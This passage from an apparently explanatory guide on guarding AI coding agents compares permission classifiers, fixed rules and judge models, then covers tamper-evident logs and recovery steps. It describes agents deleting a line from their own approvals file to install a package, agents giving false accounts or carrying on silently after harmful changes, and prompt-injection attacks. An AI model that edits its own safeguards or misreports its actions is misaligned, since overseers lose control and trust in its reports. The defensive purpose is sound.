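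An outside test found a much higher miss rate, up to 81%, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). It also found that 36.8% of actions never came within the classifier's scope. The test appears to be the one described in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which used 128 prompts that were deliberately vague about the target and the risk. Vague requests make consent harder to judge, so 81% probably overstates the miss rate in everyday work. Anthropic's 17% is also imprecise because it rests on only 52 cases.

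A later outside evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, shows little about the classifier because it mostly measured the models' own resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no safeguards.

Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode is probably an improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything.

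### Fixed rules and a model as judge

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and planted text can't influence it. But somebody has to anticipate what to forbid, and a simple rule can't determine whether the user asked for a particular deletion. A judge model can take the request into account, although it is sometimes wrong.

In their November 2026 preprint, Hegelich and colleagues compared the two on 252 test cases, made up of 132 attacks and 120 harmless calls:

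| Method | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls refused | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | 0.007 ms |
| Judge model | 100% | 98.3% | 142 ms |
| ActiveSecHarness's fixed rules, out-of-sample test | 93.9% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| The same rules after five additions | 100% | 0% | 0.03 ms |

The judge's perfect score on attacks means little, because a program that refused every call would achieve it too. The judge was a small model with four billion parameters, prompted only for a verdict of "block" or "allow". Hegelich and colleagues call this a worst case and expect a larger model to refuse far fewer harmless calls. Anthropic's 0.4% supports that expectation, although it comes from different calls. The experiment therefore shows only that this small judge is unusable.

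The result for the fixed rules is more informative, but Hegelich and colleagues wrote both the rules and the test cases. "Out-of-sample" means only that they ran this test before adding rules for the attacks that had got through. The perfect score after the additions shows only that the new rules catch the cases they were written for. There were no refusals in 120 harmless calls, but the preprint's confidence interval includes a true rate of up to 3%, or about six wrong refusals in a session of 200 calls.

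The preprint also reports a test of 12 five-step attacks. A policy that judged each step separately missed four attacks because each of their steps was permitted on its own. A stricter policy, which locked the agent down once it had read any outside text, stopped all 12 but also blocked 10 of 12 harmless jobs. ActiveSecHarness, which records where each file's contents came from, stopped all the attacks and blocked none of the harmless jobs. Twelve attacks devised for the preprint are too few to establish a success rate, but they illustrate why a check sometimes needs to take earlier steps into account.

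Judge models also do better with better evidence. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the agent's command in the container without network access, and gives a judge model a short report of what the command did. If the judge objects, Caper restores the snapshot. In 102 tasks where a project's own tool hid destructive code, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

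Wu and colleagues built that benchmark themselves, but Caper also had the lowest rate of harm on a benchmark built by other researchers, at 6.7% compared with at least 14.8% for the others. Restoring a snapshot can't bring back data that has already left the container, so Caper turns the network off.

Fixed rules are better for an agent's own permission files, because somebody can list the files and legitimate edits are rare. A judge is more useful for the many shell commands that are acceptable in one task and harmful in another.

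### Noticing a change

Harmful changes will sometimes get through, and the agent's own report is an unreliable way to detect them. In the incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account another 11% of the time. People post the worst cases publicly, so these percentages may not be typical.

A more dependable method is to compare each important file with an approved copy, or baseline. A program can do this with a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. If the current file's hash differs from the baseline's, the file has changed. The baseline and the program must be stored where the agent can't write, or it could alter them along with the file. The comparison can't show whether anyone approved the change, so the team should update the baseline only when a reviewer merges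 a proposal.

Claude Code can also run a hook that records or blocks changes to its settings, according to Anthropic's documentation from August 2026. The hook should be in a managed file, so that the agent can't remove it before changing the settings.

Comparisons miss a change that somebody reverses before the next check, and they don't show what the agent did between checks. To capture both, the team needs a log that the agent can't edit. The simplest solution is to send each entry to another machine as soon as it is written, using an account that can add entries but not change them.

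Hegelich and colleagues protect a log kept on the same machine by linking its entries. Each entry eₙ gets a hash that also depends on the previous hash, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), so changing an old entry breaks all the later links. An agent that could rewrite the whole file could recompute the hashes, so the harness also signs each entry with a key kept outside the workspace. A second key encrypts file paths and other details, because an agent that read them would learn what the guards check. The chain remains valid if somebody deletes the most recent entries, so the team should also store the number of the latest entry elsewhere.

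### Resetting an altered approvals file

Suppose nobody has protected the approvals file in the running example. The team keeps an approved copy in a repository the agent can't write to, and a job under a separate account compares the two files every 15 minutes. The check at 02:00 finds no difference. At 02:07 the agent deletes the line about packages, and at 02:08 it installs one. At 02:15 the hashes don't match, and the job alerts the developer on call, who takes these steps:

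1. **Confirm the change.** The developer compares the two files, sees that the line about packages is missing, and finds no merged proposal that removed it.
2. **Stop every agent that uses the file.** This includes the second agent that writes documentation, because it may have loaded the shorter list too.
3. **Keep the evidence.** The developer copies the altered file, the log and the state of the disk before changing anything.
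4. **Find out when the problem started.** The log puts the edit at 02:07. Without a log, the developer would have to distrust everything since the last good check at 02:00.
5. **List what followed.** The package's installation scripts ran at 02:08 with the agent's rights. They could have changed any file the agent could write and copied any credential it could read.
6. **Rebuild the environment.** Restoring the approvals file brings back the prompt but doesn't remove the package or anything its scripts changed. The developer therefore returns to a snapshot from before 02:07, or builds a new environment from the reviewed definition.
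7. **Replace exposed credentials.** A snapshot can't make a copied key secret again, so the developer revokes every key the scripts could have read and issues new ones.
8. **Test the result.** The developer compares the hashes again, starts a session and checks that a request to install a harmless package produces a prompt.
9. **Remove the cause.** If a planted bug report prompted the edit, the next agent will read it too unless somebody deletes it. The developer also makes the approvals file read-only.

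Recovery is much easier when a clean snapshot exists. Of the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, often because the user had no backup or hadn't yet committed the work.
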